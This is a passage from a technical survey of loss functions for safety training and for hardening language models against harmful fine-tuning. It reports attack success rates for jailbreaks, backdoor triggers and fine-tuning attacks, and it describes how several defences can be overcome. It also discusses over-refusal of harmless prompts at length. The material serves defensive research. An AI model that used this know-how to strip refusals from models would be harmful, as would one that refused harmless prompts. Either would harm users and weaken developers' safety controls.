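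Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's own method uses the ordinary DPO loss. It gradually disables the neurons that matter most for refusals, so that the rest of the network has to learn to refuse, and restores them at the end of training. The average success rate of attacks on Gemma fell to 13.2%, and Gemma refused 4 of 100 harmless prompts. It probably refused so few because the training data included other harmless prompts from XSTest. Still, the result suggests that DPO can teach refusals well when something else in the training compensates for its weaknesses.

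### Adding safety labels to DPO

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2025) keeps DPO's form but stops the loss from favouring an unsafe response over a safe one. It starts from the goal of maximising the reward, minus the drift penalty, while giving unsafe responses zero probability. Setting the reward of every unsafe response to minus infinity has the same effect. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a safe response then beats an unsafe one with certainty.

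For a dataset this means something simple. Each response needs a label $h$, which is 1 if it is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. When annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, SafeDPO swaps the pair. It then adds one parameter, $\Delta$, to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SafeDPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(m - \Delta(h_l - h_w)\big)\big].$$

If both responses have the same label, the extra term is zero. If only the dispreferred one is unsafe, the gradient weight becomes $\sigma(\Delta - m)$. With $\Delta$ at 3, a pair whose margin $m$ has reached 3 still has a weight of 0.5, where ordinary DPO would give it 0.05. SafeDPO therefore trains longer on the pairs that matter for safety. Its loss still depends only on the margin between the two responses, so training can widen the margin without making the safe response more likely.

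The swap also helps defend against data contributors who flip a pair so that the harmful answer is preferred. SafeDPO flips the pair back, as long as the safety labels come from someone else.

Developers should check how an implementation treats pairs in which both responses are unsafe. Kim and colleagues' formula keeps them, which trains the model to prefer one harmful response to another. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, say that SafeDPO discards these pairs, which is safer.

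### Suan

Cherednichenko and Klypa found that DPO and SafeDPO made models safer at the price of more over-refusal and worse answers. Their alternative, Suan, has a preference term and a separate penalty for drift:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}} = -\log\sigma(d + \tau) + \beta\sum_{y \in \{y_w, y_l\}}\log\cosh\!\left(\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right), \qquad d = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}.$$

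The weight on the preference term is $\sigma(-d-\tau)$. DPO starts every pair at a weight of one half, whereas Suan gives little weight to pairs that the starting model already ranks correctly. A positive $\tau$ (Suan uses 1) lowers the weight further, the opposite of SafeDPO's $\Delta$. This is meant to avoid overtraining on refusals the model has already learned.

The second term pulls both responses back towards their original probabilities. Its gradient coefficient is $\sigma\big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big) - \frac{1}{2}$, multiplied by $\beta$. If the preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 3, the coefficient is −0.45 and training raises it again. The coefficient never exceeds one half in size, so the penalty can't overwhelm the rest of the loss. In a run on Gemma 2, preferred responses became much less likely under DPO and SafeDPO, and Suan largely prevented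 this.

Cherednichenko and Klypa compared the losses on eight model families, starting each time from a model without safety training. DPO and SafeDPO gave the lowest attack success rates on four sets of harmful requests, but refused more harmless ones. IPO refused few harmless requests but improved safety only slightly. Suan came close to DPO on safety without DPO's extra refusals or loss of quality. Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned Suan's settings but used published defaults for the other methods, which gives Suan an advantage of unknown size.

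The formula also has a possible weakness when the preferred response is a short refusal. The gap $d$ compares the probabilities of whole responses, which are usually lower for longer responses. Suppose a 10-token refusal has a log-probability of −10 and a 100-token harmful answer has −30. The gap is 20 in favour of the refusal, and the pair's weight is about one in a billion. The model would then learn almost nothing from the pair's preference term, even if it usually complied with the request. Dividing each log-probability by the response's length, as ORPO does, might avoid this. A developer whose data pair short refusals with long harmful answers should check the weights before relying on Suan.

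### Resisting prompts does not mean resisting training

The main experiments on DOOR and Suan test models with harmful prompts and do not train them further. Cherednichenko and Klypa tested SafeDPO the same way, but more mildly than Zhao and colleagues, leaving resistance to jailbreaks for future work. None of these results shows that the refusals would survive fine-tuning.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested one of DOOR's ingredients both ways. They gave Llama-2-7B-Chat additional training on refusing after a harmful beginning, then attacked it with prompts and with fine-tuning. The figures are attack success rates in per cent:

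| Test | Original model | With the additional training |
|---|---|---|
| Short harmful beginning | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Optimised string added to the request | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Many different sampling settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| SFT on harmful answers | 88.9 | 55.2 |
| SFT that makes the model see itself as wholly obedient | 79.5 | 53.9 |
| SFT that plants a backdoor, with the trigger present | 90.9 | 80.0 |
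| SFT on harmless dialogue summaries | 23.4 | 2.1 |

The additional training nearly eliminated the first attack and greatly reduced the accidental damage from harmless summaries. But an attacker who could fine-tune the model on harmful answers still succeeded more than half the time. DOOR's unlearning term might lower that rate, though nobody has shown that it does. A developer who expects attackers to fine-tune the model needs a separate defence, such as those for released weights in the next section.

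### Holding the first tokens in place

Qi and colleagues designed a loss that protects the first few tokens of each response. It is meant for providers, which still control the loss during a customer's training job.

Qi and colleagues chose the first tokens because safety training seems to change little else. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its responses to the harmful requests in HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model, which had no safety training, answered 68.6% of those requests harmfully. When they started its responses with "I apologize, but I cannot", the harmful rate fell to 2.1%. Harmful fine-tuning also had its largest gradients at the first tokens, and changed the model's predictions most there.

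Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of target token $t$ under the model in training, divided by its probability under the original safe model. The ratio starts at 1 and rises as the token becomes likelier. The constrained loss replaces ordinary SFT with

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\big(\beta_t\log\rho_t\big)\right],$$

where each token position has its own limit parameter $\beta_t$. Compared with SFT, the gradient for token $t$ has an additional weight of

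$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+\rho_t^{\,\beta_t}}.$$

Consider a token that would begin a compliant answer and has an original probability of 0.01:

| Probability now | Weight if $\beta_t$ = 0.1 | Weight if $\beta_t$ = 0.5 | Weight if $\beta_t$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.0008 |

With a small $\beta_t$, training can make the token likely almost as easily as in SFT, but with $\beta_t$ at 2, the token's gradient has nearly vanished by the time its probability reaches 0.10. Qi and colleagues used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The low value for later tokens means the customer can still teach the model the body of an answer.

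In the paper's tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the constraint cut attack success from 88.9% to 4.6% after SFT on harmful answers, and from 90.9% to 10.9% after the backdoor attack. It also reduced the damage from harmless jobs, cutting attack success after training on dialogue summaries from 23.4% to 3.2%. The customer's results suffered little, except on school mathematics, where accuracy was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. The constraint protected Gemma 1.1 7B similarly, with no loss in mathematics.

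Both the position and the strength of the limits mattered. With a $\beta_t$ of 0.1 at every position, attack success after training on harmful answers was 86.2%. Raising $\beta_t$ to 2 at every position cut attack success to 0.5%, but mathematics accuracy after fine-tuning was only 2.1%, which would have made the model useless to the customer.

Before training has changed any token's probability, every weight is 1 (the first row of the table) and the constraint does nothing, so a large first update can break the model's refusals. Qi and colleagues therefore began with small updates and increased them gradually. Without this warm-up, attack success after training on harmful answers rose from 4.6% to 29.1%.

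The constrained loss was tested only on SFT jobs, and a DPO job would need a further limit. The constraint slows increases in a token's probability, but DPO can do damage by making refusals less likely. The NPO term in DOOR works in the opposite direction, since its weight shrinks as a response becomes less probable. A provider could apply a similar limit to the first tokens of dispreferred responses. This idea is untested, and it would also make it harder for customers to reduce over-refusal.

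### Later tests of the constraint

*Attack via Overfitting* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2025) still reached a 92.11% attack success rate on Llama-2-7B under this constraint, using only harmless data.

Newer models have also done worse with harmful data. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, trained several on ordinary tasks with 10% harmful examples mixed in. They compared the constrained loss with plain SFT and with their own method, PACT. These are attack success rates on HarmBench, in per cent:

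| Model and task | Before | Plain SFT | Constrained loss | PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, school mathematics | 7.0 | 94.5 | 80.0 | 29.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news topics | 7.0 | 95.0 | 45.5 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school mathematics | 9.5 | 87.0 | 78.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, school mathematics | 0.0 | 86.0 | 42.5 | 14.5 |

In the first row, the constraint also stopped Qwen from learning the task. Its accuracy in mathematics stayed at 56%, while plain SFT reached 82% and PACT 81%. Different training settings may explain part of the gap from Qi and colleagues' results, since the warm-up mattered so much there. The choice of test also matters. The same constrained Qwen model had an attack success rate of only 10.9% on StrongREJECT, so a provider using only that benchmark would have thought the fine-tuning job fairly safe.

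PACT adds a penalty to SFT for changing the probabilities of 50 "safety tokens", such as "I", "cannot" and "but". Wang and colleagues chose tokens that a safety-trained model uses much more than its base model does when responding to harmful requests. With an ordinary KL penalty on the whole vocabulary, attacks on Qwen still succeeded 73.0% of the time on the news task. Restricting the penalty to the safety tokens lowered this to 69.0%, and giving the most important tokens more weight lowered it to 51.5%.

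The largest improvement came from correcting the reference model. During training on a harmful example, the reference model reads the harmful answer up to the current token and predicts the next one. Having read a compliant beginning, it no longer expects a refusal, so staying close to it offers little protection. PACT mixes in the predictions that the reference model makes when it sees the answer without the prompt, which keep more probability on the safety tokens. Attack success then fell to 10.5%. (The final version, which relaxes this correction later in the response, scored 13.5%.)

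PACT held up much better than the constrained loss, but on the mathematics task, attacks on Qwen still succeeded at about four times the original rate. Wang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, which is an important omission because a method that preserves the probability of words like "cannot" could plausibly also preserve or increase mistaken refusals.

### A penalty protects only what it measures

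The constrained loss, PACT and an ordinary drift penalty all compare the model with its original version on the customer's examples. If those examples are harmless, the loss doesn't measure how the model responds to harmful requests.

A simplified model shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability $\sigma(s)$, where the score $s$ is −8 for harmless prompts and 4 for harmful ones. It then refuses 0.03% of harmless prompts and 98% of harmful ones. Now let training lower every score by 6:

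| Prompts | Refusals before | Refusals after | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0.03% | 0.0001% | 0.0003 |
| Harmful | 98% | 12% | 3.2 |

The model has lost most of its refusals, but a penalty measured on harmless prompts has barely changed. The same penalty would be about ten thousand times larger if it were measured on harmful prompts. A real model has no single score like this, but the studies in an earlier section suggest that its refusals of harmless and harmful prompts partly share a mechanism. This may also help explain why the KL penalty gave so little protection from jailbreaks in Vennemeyer and colleagues' comparison of six objectives.

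A penalty on harmless examples can still help when the damage also shows up on those examples. Qi and colleagues noticed that chat models tend to begin ordinary answers with phrases like "Sure, I'd be happy to help", whereas task data often start directly with the answer. This mismatch produces unusually large gradients on the first tokens, which may disturb refusals as a side effect. Limiting how much training changes the model's predictions for those tokens would reduce this accidental damage, which is consistent with the good results on summaries. But it may not protect against a customer who looks for harmless data that the limit does not affect.

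### Adding harmful prompts to the customer's job

The direct remedy is for the provider to add harmful prompts of its own, written as a set $H$, to every job. It can then measure drift where it matters:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{customer}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in H}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big].$$

In the simplified model above, this penalty would strongly resist the change. A simpler option is to replace the penalty with SFT on refusals to the same prompts. The penalty is lowest when the model refuses exactly as often as it did before the job, while SFT keeps pushing towards refusal even if the model already refuses more than it did then. The penalty should therefore cause less over-refusal, though a direct comparison would have to confirm that.

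The best evidence for adding refusals comes from Chen and colleagues, whose plain SFT mixture reduced over-refusal without lowering safety scores, but their data contained no attack. If a customer submits harmful answers to requests like those in $H$, the loss trains the model both to refuse and to answer such requests, and the outcome depends on $\lambda$ and on how much harmful data the customer supplies. Requests unlike any in $H$ may get less protection, as TokenBuncher's tests with unfamiliar requests showed.

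Even a penalty that fails to keep the model safe can be useful as a warning. PACT's penalty was much larger on harmful training examples than on ordinary ones. A provider could log such a penalty throughout a training job and pause the job for review if the penalty rises sharply.

The clearest measurements of how much a defence increases over-refusal come from safety training, not from customers' jobs. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko tested Deep Refusal, an earlier training defence, on Llama 3 8B. It lowered average attack success across their reworded requests from 48.3% to 21.8%, but raised the number of harmless prompts the model refused from 5 to 48 out of 100. Circuit Breaker, also called representation rerouting, lowered attack success further, to 16.1%, while the model refused only 4 harmless prompts. A large increase in over-refusal is therefore avoidable, and a provider can't infer the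 size of the increase from the gain in safety.

A provider that adds refusals to customers' training jobs should also include harmless prompts that sound risky, paired with answers, as Chen and colleagues did, and measure over-refusal before and after training. Otherwise, the training could increase mistaken refusals for a customer who wanted to reduce them.

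## Hardening a model before its weights are released

A provider can add safety terms to a customer's training job because the provider runs the job. Once the weights are released, anyone who has them can train the model without the developer, who controls only the starting weights. Hardening aims to find starting weights that serve ordinary users as well as before but are difficult to fine-tune for harmful purposes.

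### Two ways to spoil an attack

An attacker usually wants a model that complies with harmful requests and is still capable. *A Few Steps Further* surveys fifteen hardening methods and sorts them by which of these two results they try to prevent. Anchoring methods try to stop the model from learning harmful answers. Self-destruction methods allow the learning but try to make it ruin the model's general ability.

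The developer also has to leave the model useful to everyone else. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for a hardened model. Corrupting it should take an attacker more training steps, and it should perform as well as the original on harmless tasks, resist harmful data that the developer never saw, and still learn harmless tasks normally. The last condition is hard to meet because harmful and harmless fine-tuning use the same optimiser and often similar text.

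More safety training of the usual kind does not make a model resist later training on harmful data. Rosati and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B-chat extra SFT on refusals, which changed what it said at release, and then attacked it by training it on harmful data. Even in the mildest attack, its average harmfulness rose to 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for the original model under the same attack.

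### Four loss templates

*A Few Steps Further* reduces the fifteen methods to four loss templates. Each starts from an ordinary safety-training loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}} = \mathcal{L}_s + \mathcal{L}_c$, where $\mathcal{L}_s$ is low when the model refuses harmful requests and $\mathcal{L}_c$ is low when it does harmless tasks well. An attacker tries to lower the harmful loss $\mathcal{L}_h$, which is the SFT loss on harmful requests paired with harmful answers.

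| Template | What the loss adds | Aim | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded perturbation | Refusals must survive small changes to the model | Anchoring | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
| Information removal | Harmful text must produce uninformative internal activity | Anchoring | RepNoise, KT-IPA |
| Simulated attack | The model must behave as intended after a practice attack | Either | Booster, Antibody, MLAC, TAR, CTRAP, KT-IPA |
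| Coupling | Learning harmful answers must damage harmless skills | Self-destruction | SEAM, SDD |

The categories of hardening methods overlap. AntiDote, for example, trains a model to keep preferring safe responses while a second network generates harmful patches to the model's weights, which is also a kind of simulated attack.

Every template's formula relies on an assumption about the attacker, and nothing enforces that assumption once the weights are released. In all 72 of the long attacks covered in the next section, the model ended up more harmful than it started.

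### Keeping refusals stable under small changes

The first template trains the model on the worst small change that the developer can find:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(1)}(\theta) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(\theta) + \max_{\delta \in \Delta} \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta).$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the model's weights or activations, $\Delta$ is the set of changes considered, and $\lambda$ sets how much harmless skills count.

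Huang, Hu and Liu (2024) applied this idea to the model's internal activity in *Vaccine*. They had noticed that fine-tuning on partly harmful data shifts this activity even on the examples from safety training, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. *Vaccine* therefore shifts the activity deliberately during safety training and teaches the model to refuse anyway.

Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first runs a harmful prompt and its refusal through the model and computes how the loss would respond to a change in the activity $e_l$ of each layer $l$. For small shifts $\epsilon_l$, the loss changes by about $\sum_l \epsilon_l^\top \nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}$. If the total length of the shifts cannot exceed $\rho$, the most damaging choice is

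$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{\nabla_{e_l}\mathcal{L}}{\lVert \nabla_e \mathcal{L} \rVert},$$

where the denominator is the length of the gradient over all layers together. The second pass adds these shifts, recomputes the loss, and uses its gradient to update the weights.

Suppose a model has two layers whose gradients have lengths of 0.3 and 0.4, for a total length of 0.5. With $\rho = 2$, Vaccine shifts the layers' activations by 1.2 and 1.6, which raises the loss by about $0.3 \times 1.2 + 0.4 \times 1.6 = 1$. In general, the loss rises by about $\rho$ times the total gradient length, so training under these shifts makes refusals less sensitive to changes in the model's activations.

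Vaccine was built for fine-tuning services, where most of a customer's data may be harmless, and its effect was modest even there. After fine-tuning on a sentiment task with 10% harmful data, a Llama-2-7B model trained with Vaccine gave unsafe responses to 48.2% of harmful requests, compared with 55.2% for one given ordinary safety training. The Vaccine model's rate was already 43.8% before this fine-tuning. A larger $\rho$ reduced unsafe responses further but lowered accuracy on the customer's task.

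Several related methods choose $\Delta$ differently. T-Vaccine shifts only selected layers, and VAA perturbs the weights while focusing on the safety examples the model currently handles worst. SAM-unlearning combines weight perturbations with NPO, the unlearning loss that DOOR uses. LoX needs no further training because it extends the main directions of the weight change that safety training has already made.

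The size of $\Delta$ reflects how strong an attack the defence assumes. Vaccine assumes that harmful training will shift the model's activations by no more than about $\rho$, but anyone who has the weights can keep training until the shift is larger.

### Removing the information an attacker would use

The second template tries to take out the dangerous knowledge that safety training leaves in the model:

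$$\mathcal{L}^{(2)}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta) - \beta\,\mathcal{L}_h(\theta).$$

Because of the minus sign, training raises the harmful loss, which makes harmful answers less likely. $R_{\text{purge}}$ penalises useful structure in the model's activity on harmful text. The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two terms. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from keeping outputs safe to removing the information that makes harmful abilities recoverable.

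RepNoise, the method in *Representation Noising*, needs the $R_{\text{purge}}$ term because making harmful answers unlikely can leave the model's earlier layers almost unchanged. Let $X$ be a harmful text, $Z$ the activity it produces inside the model, and $Y$ the model's output. The output depends on the text only through that activity, so

$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. If the activity reveals nothing about the text, the output can't either.

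At each step, RepNoise runs harmless text through the model and lowers the usual loss. It runs harmful questions and answers through the model and raises the loss on those. It also records each layer's activity on the harmful text and pulls it towards random noise $n$ from a Gaussian distribution. The distance it reduces is the maximum mean discrepancy,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(z,n)] + \mathbb{E}[k(n,n')],$$

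where $k$ measures the similarity between two vectors, and $z'$ and $n'$ are second samples of activity and noise. For suitable choices of $k$, the distance is zero only when activity and noise have the same distribution.

A large collection of activity vectors can look like Gaussian noise as a whole even if each text still produces its own recognisable vector, so a small distance from the noise doesn't prove that the information is gone. But the experiments suggest that RepNoise removed some of it, since a simple classifier using the hardened model's activity was significantly worse at telling harmful inputs from harmless ones.

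Rosati and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat at six strengths, using only harmful data. These are average harmfulness scores from 0 to 1:

| Defence | Before attack | Mildest attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| Vaccine | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.76 |
| RepNoise without the noise term | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.77 |
| RepNoise | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 |

The noise term accounts for nearly all of the protection against the strongest attack. It also has to change the early layers. When Rosati and colleagues froze roughly the first third of the layers during hardening, even the mildest attack raised harmfulness to 0.73. Freezing the last third made almost no difference.

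RepNoise had little effect on ordinary use. Accuracy on MMLU went from 46% to 45%, and the hardened model learned five harmless text-generation tasks as well as the original did. However, learning one of those tasks weakened the defence. The mildest attack then raised harmfulness to 0.27 instead of 0.08, so harmless fine-tuning may gradually undo the hardening.

The protection also depended on the attack data. RepNoise resisted attacks using types of harm left out of the hardening data when the hardening and attack data both came from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions and answers. Training on a different set of harmful questions could break it, and so could stronger attacks using the original set. The Booster study below tested RepNoise on a service customer's data and found almost no benefit: 32.1% of responses were unsafe, compared with 33.7% after ordinary safety training.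 That study hardened a different starting model using small adapters, and Rosati and colleagues say their method is sensitive to its settings, so neither result establishes how well a new developer's version would work.

The loss assumes that the attacker needs the internal features that the defender's harmful examples reveal, and cannot easily rebuild them. The defender has to guess what the attacker's data will look like.

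### Practising against a simulated attack

The third template includes an attack in the training loop:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(3)}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta).$$

The simulated attack turns the current weights $\theta$ into attacked weights $\theta'$, and $R$ penalises whatever the developer does not want to see there.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, used an attack of a single step. Their loss is

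$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Booster}} = \mathcal{L}_s(\theta) + \lambda\big[\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \mathcal{L}_h(\theta')\big], \qquad \theta' = \theta - a\,\frac{\nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\theta)}{\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L}_h(\theta) \rVert},$$

where $a$ is the length of the simulated step. The bracket measures how much progress the attacker makes in that step. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the safety loss on harmful prompts paired with refusals.
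2. Compute the gradient of the harmful loss at the current weights.
3. Take the simulated step on a temporary copy and compute the harmful gradient again.
4. Discard the copy and update the real weights with $\nabla\mathcal{L}_s(\theta) + \lambda\big[\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta) - \nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta')\big]$.

The last formula leaves out how $\theta'$ itself depends on $\theta$, because an exact calculation would need second derivatives.

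For a short step, the attacker's progress is about $a\lVert\nabla\mathcal{L}_h(\theta)\rVert$, so Booster moves the model toward weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat. The loss can still be low at those weights. Suppose one model's harmful loss falls from 3.0 to 2.2 in the simulated step, while another's falls from 1.5 to 1.4. The second scores better under Booster because its loss falls less, although it fits harmful answers better from the start. The update also contains a term that lowers the harmful loss at the current weights. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found that their hardened model started with a fairly low harmful loss, which then fell slowly during an attack.

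Booster worked much better than Vaccine on a service customer's mixed data. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses from Llama-2-7B after it learned the sentiment task:

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary safety training | Vaccine | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| 5% | 21.9 | 12.1 | 4.8 |
| 10% | 33.7 | 28.3 | 8.3 |
| 20% | 61.7 | 55.2 | 25.5 |

Booster's protection weakened as the share of harmful data grew and as the total amount of training data grew. With 10% harmful data but two and a half times as many examples, 50.9% of the Booster model's responses were unsafe. On a general instruction-following task, Booster reduced unsafe responses only slightly, from 40.7% to 36.7%.

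Poorly chosen settings could make a hardened model less safe than one with no hardening. Raising the simulated step length from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the rate of unsafe responses from 8.3% to 72.4%, more than twice the rate with no hardening. A developer therefore has to test the finished model by attacking it and can't rely on the training loss. Training on 50 harmful examples worked about as well as training on 5,000, but 20 were too few. Hardening took about three and a half times as long as ordinary safety training.

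TAR, from *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), simulates longer attacks and was designed for released weights. The developer first applies a safeguard that doesn't have to resist tampering. TAR then samples an attack, runs it for several steps of full fine-tuning, and measures a tamper-resistance loss at points along the way. Differentiating through the whole attack would take too much compute, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights and applies the gradient computed at the attacked weights to the original ones.

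The choice of tamper-resistance loss made a large difference. The developer can raise the attacked model's loss on harmful text, or raise the entropy of its predictions on that text so that every next token becomes about equally likely. Raising the loss penalises only the recorded answers and can continue without limit, whereas entropy has a maximum and covers all possible answers. TAR can also use a preference loss that trains the attacked copy to favour refusals. This loss makes the same comparison as ordinary refusal training, but the developer applies it after an attack.

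CTRAP uses the third template for self-destruction. It simulates one harmful step and then trains the attacked copy to produce a fixed error token on ordinary dialogue. If $e$ is that token, the added term has the form

$$R_{\text{CTRAP}}(\theta') = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{dialogue}}\big[\log \pi_{\theta'}(e \mid x)\big].$$

The model should answer normally before an attack, but a real harmful update should move its weights towards a point where it can give almost no useful answers, even to harmless questions.

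This template assumes that the real attack will resemble the simulated one in length, step size and data. Booster and CTRAP simulate one step of the attack. TAR simulates more, but anyone who holds the weights can keep training past the last simulated step.

### A preference-type loss for hardening

KT-IPA combines the second and third templates with a loss from preference training. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *On Weaponization-Resistant Large Language Models with Prospect Theoretic Alignment* (2025). It is named after Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. People compare an outcome with a reference point, become less sensitive to further gains or losses as the total grows, and typically weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, the median person weighed losses 2.25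 times as heavily as gains.

Ethayarajh and colleagues turned this theory into a training loss, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO). It needs only a label for each response, desirable or undesirable, and no preference pairs. Let $r = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ be how far training has raised a response's log-probability, and let $z_0$ be the reference point, an estimate of how far the model has drifted from its reference overall. The loss is

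$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable},\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable}.\end{cases}$$

The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much desirable and undesirable responses count, and $\lambda_y$ is whichever one applies to response $y$. Both default to 1, so standard KTO does not include loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving undesirable responses more total weight for tasks such as preventing toxic text, which would also suit refusal training.

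KTO differs from DPO most on responses that the model gets badly wrong. Writing $u = \beta(r - z_0)$, the gradient of either kind of response carries a weight proportional to $\sigma(u)\,\sigma(-u)$. The table compares this with the DPO weight for a pair whose margin $m$ has the same size. For KTO, "wrong" means that an undesirable response has become much likelier or a desirable one much less likely:

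| State of the example | KTO weight | DPO weight |
|---|---|---|
| Badly wrong ($u = 4$ for an undesirable response, $m = -4$) | 0.018 | 0.982 |
| Neutral ($u = 0$, $m = 0$) | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Well learned ($u = -4$ for an undesirable response, $m = 4$) | 0.018 | 0.018 |

DPO makes its largest updates on examples the model gets badly wrong, while KTO makes almost no update on them. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as useful protection from mislabelled data, though they warn that KTO may also keep the model from learning from difficult but correctly labelled examples.

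KTO has some practical advantages for hardening. Unlike RepNoise, it lets a developer train against harmful answers without having a matching refusal for each one. The push against a harmful answer also fades once that answer has become unlikely, as it does in NPO.

According to *A Few Steps Further*, KT-IPA hardens the model in two phases:

- The first removes harmful representations. It maps the model's internal activity on harmful inputs onto random target vectors. RepNoise, by contrast, matches the activity to a noise distribution.
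- The second is adversarial. It samples simulated attacks and trains the model against them inside an objective based on prospect theory.

The order makes sense because the first phase removes features that an attack would reuse, and the second trains the model against attacks that try to restore them.

The fading weight could weaken the adversarial phase if the objective keeps KTO's standard form and compares the attacked copy with the model before the attack. A strong simulated attack would make harmful answers far more likely than before, and KTO would then give them so little weight that training would hardly reduce their likelihood. The simulated attacks would have to be strong enough to train a useful defence but mild enough to leave a gradient large enough to learn from. A smaller $\beta$ would widen that range.

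KTO's protection from bad data also ends at release, because it comes from the loss the developer trains with. An attacker can use SFT instead, which produces large gradients on exactly the improbable harmful tokens that would have little or no effect under KTO. Any lasting resistance in KT-IPA must therefore come from the weights that its two phases produce. *A Few Steps Further* classifies KT-IPA but does not include it among the six defences it attacked, so its place in the taxonomy shows only what the method was designed to do, not that it works.

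### Making harmful learning costly

The fourth template links the two kinds of learning directly:

$$\mathcal{L}^{(4)}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{couple}}(\theta).$$

The coupling term is low when training on harmful data would damage performance on harmless data.

A model with two parameters, $u$ and $v$, shows how this can work. Let its losses be

$$\mathcal{L}_h = \tfrac{1}{2}(u-2)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_c = \tfrac{1}{2}(1+uv)^2,$$

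and suppose the developer releases it with $u = 0$. The harmless loss is then 0.5 for every value of $v$, so ordinary users can't tell one value from another. The gradients, with the $u$ component first, are

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_h = (u-2,\ 0), \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_c = \big(v(1+uv),\ u(1+uv)\big).$$

If $v = 0$, the harmless gradient at release is zero and the attacker can raise $u$ freely. If the developer has moved $v$ to 1, the gradients are $(-2, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, which point in exactly opposite directions. An attack step of size 0.1 moves $u$ to 0.2, and the harmless loss should rise by about $-0.1 \times (-2 \times 1) = 0.2$. The exact values are close to that:

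| Stage of the attack | $u$ | Harmful loss | Harmless loss if $v = 0$ | Harmless loss if $v = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one step | 0.2 | 1.62 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| End | 2 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 4.50 |

Both attacks succeed in lowering the harmful loss to zero. Only the hardened model loses its harmless ability along the way.

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, built this kind of trap into real models with SEAM. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless data. SEAM minimises

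$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SEAM}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlearn}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}} + \beta\cos(g_a, g_b).$$

The unlearning term makes harmful answers less likely, and the refusal term is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals. The cosine similarity between the gradients falls to −1 as they become opposed.

To reduce the cosine, SEAM has to know how each gradient would change if the weights changed, which again involves second derivatives. It estimates them by moving the weights a tiny distance $\epsilon$ and measuring the gradients again. With $\bar{g}_a$ and $\bar{g}_b$ as the gradients scaled to length 1 and $c$ as their cosine, the estimate is

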